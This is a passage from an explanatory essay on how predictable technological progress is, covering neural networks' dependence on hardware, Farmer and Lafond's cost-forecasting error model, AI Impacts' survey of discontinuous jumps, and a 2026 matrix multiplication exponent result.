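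The closeness score would have risen quickly as the robots moved up the corridor, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would have predicted success shortly before progress stopped. When a valley is several changes wide, as in the 100-bit puzzle, the scores alone don't show whether the search is about to cross it or will stay stuck indefinitely.

### Ideas ahead of their computers

AI researchers may have spent decades in a dead end of this kind. In the 1960s the best-known neural network was the perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969) Minsky and Papert proved that such single-layer networks can't solve some simple problems, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input must be enough to pass the threshold alone, so the two together pass it too. A network with another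 layer can solve the problem, but there was not yet a widely known way to train one.

Backpropagation supplied the method, and it became well known in 1986. But most AI researchers still preferred other approaches until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network whose main techniques were more than twenty years old. It got 15% of the images wrong by the contest's measure, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

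Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains the delay by arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which many simple processors can do at the same time. The standard chips of the 1980s and 1990s were built to do one thing after another. Graphics chips, developed to draw pictures for video games, suited neural networks better. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

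Graphics chips played roughly the same role for neural networks as the acetate mutation played for citrate use. Both spread because they were useful for something else, and both happened to make a different advance possible.

A rough calculation supports Hooker's explanation. Krizhevsky's network trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. If computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, comparable machines in 1990 were about 2,000 times slower, and the same training would have taken about thirty years. The contest also supplied more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1990. Neural networks were often no better than other methods on the computers of that time, which helps explain why researchers found them disappointing.

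So neural networks were held back mostly by the computers of the time. An ordinary dead end lasts until someone finds a way around it, but here the fitness landscape changed as computers improved, and a poor variant became a good one with little alteration. Neglect may still have delayed progress by some years, because with few people working on neural networks, nobody had much reason to test them on the newest chips.

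These two explanations have different consequences for forecasting. If an idea only needs faster computers, the trend in computing power gives at least a rough date for when it will work. But forecasters have to know which idea that is, and in 1990 supporters of many neglected ideas said theirs only needed more computing power.

Hooker worries that the same thing is happening again. Companies now design chips for neural networks, so an approach that needs different operations runs slowly on them and looks worse than it is. If the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects is possible, today's hardware might make it harder to recognize.

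### How well trends forecast themselves

Other technologies have a longer record. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) collected the costs of 53 technologies over time, including computer memory, solar panels and chemicals. For each point in the record, they forecast later costs using only the earlier ones, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

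Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. Let *K* be the typical size of a shock. A forecaster who has *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead makes two kinds of error:

1. The shocks of the next *τ* years add up. Independent shocks partly cancel, so their combined variance (the square of the typical error) is *K*<sup>2</sup>*τ*.
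2. The forecaster doesn't know the true yearly change, only an estimate with variance *K*<sup>2</sup>/*m*. This mistake repeats every year in the same direction, which contributes *K*<sup>2</sup>*τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*.

The typical error is therefore *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*).

Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years, with typical shocks of 15%. One year ahead, the typical forecast error is about 15%. Ten years ahead, the forecast cost is 37% of today's, but anything from 21% to 64% would be unsurprising. Twenty years ahead, the forecast is 14%, with a range from 6% to 32%.

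Real shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar, which makes forecast errors somewhat larger. After allowing for this, Farmer and Lafond found that the errors of past forecasts for very different technologies were spread about as widely as their theory predicts. Forecasters can therefore know how uncertain to be, which is useful even when the range is wide.

The method doesn't require knowing how engineers will cut the cost. As with the bacteria, the total is easier to forecast than the steps. But the method works only while the future resembles the past, and it can't be used to forecast abilities that don't exist yet and so have no price.

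### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where such forecasts would have failed badly. Its survey of discontinuous progress, updated in 2020, examined 38 historical trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the length of bridges. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump.

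That share is too high to apply to technology in general, because the researchers chose many trends where they already suspected a jump. Large jumps do happen, but they were uncommon even among likely candidates.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons why technologies sometimes advance in sudden jumps. First, few people may be working on them. Guns improved gradually because many people worked on them for centuries, while so little effort went into powered flight that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Second, some technologies don't work at all until every part is in place. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so even a large research programme produced a sudden result.

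AI no longer meets the first condition, since companies spend enormous sums on it. It is much harder to judge whether AI meets the second. The essay argues that progress will probably be continuous, because AI systems that speed up research slightly will come before systems that speed it up enormously. But it accepts that a threshold in the nature of intelligence could still produce a jump, and earlier trends would not reveal it.

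### An exponent that few expected

If blind variation were the only source of unpredictability, progress made by deliberate design should be predictable. Mathematics is a good test of this because people can examine the reason for each step of a proof.

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or tables of numbers, takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the method taught in schools. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.376 by 1990, but over the next 34 years they got it down only to 2.371. Many researchers expected that it could eventually be lowered to 2. It can't go below 2 because any method has to read all the numbers in the tables.

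In October 2026 OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have independently proved the October result.

At the pace of 1990 to 2024, the step from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken about a thousand years, which would place it among AI Impacts' large discontinuities. At the average pace since 1969, it would have taken only about fifteen. The size of a jump depends heavily on the earlier trend used for comparison, but no one could have predicted from either trend that the step would come in October 2026.

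OpenAI's system may have tried and discarded many ideas before finding its proof. People would still call the finished method designed, because it works for reasons that mathematicians can follow and check. However, being able to explain the solution afterwards did not help anyone predict when it would arrive.

Experts predicted the result no better than the trend did. Researchers who expected an exponent of 2 were right that a large improvement was possible but wrong about where it would end. Extrapolating from the October jump will also give a wrong forecast, because the November proof shows that the exponent can't fall any further.
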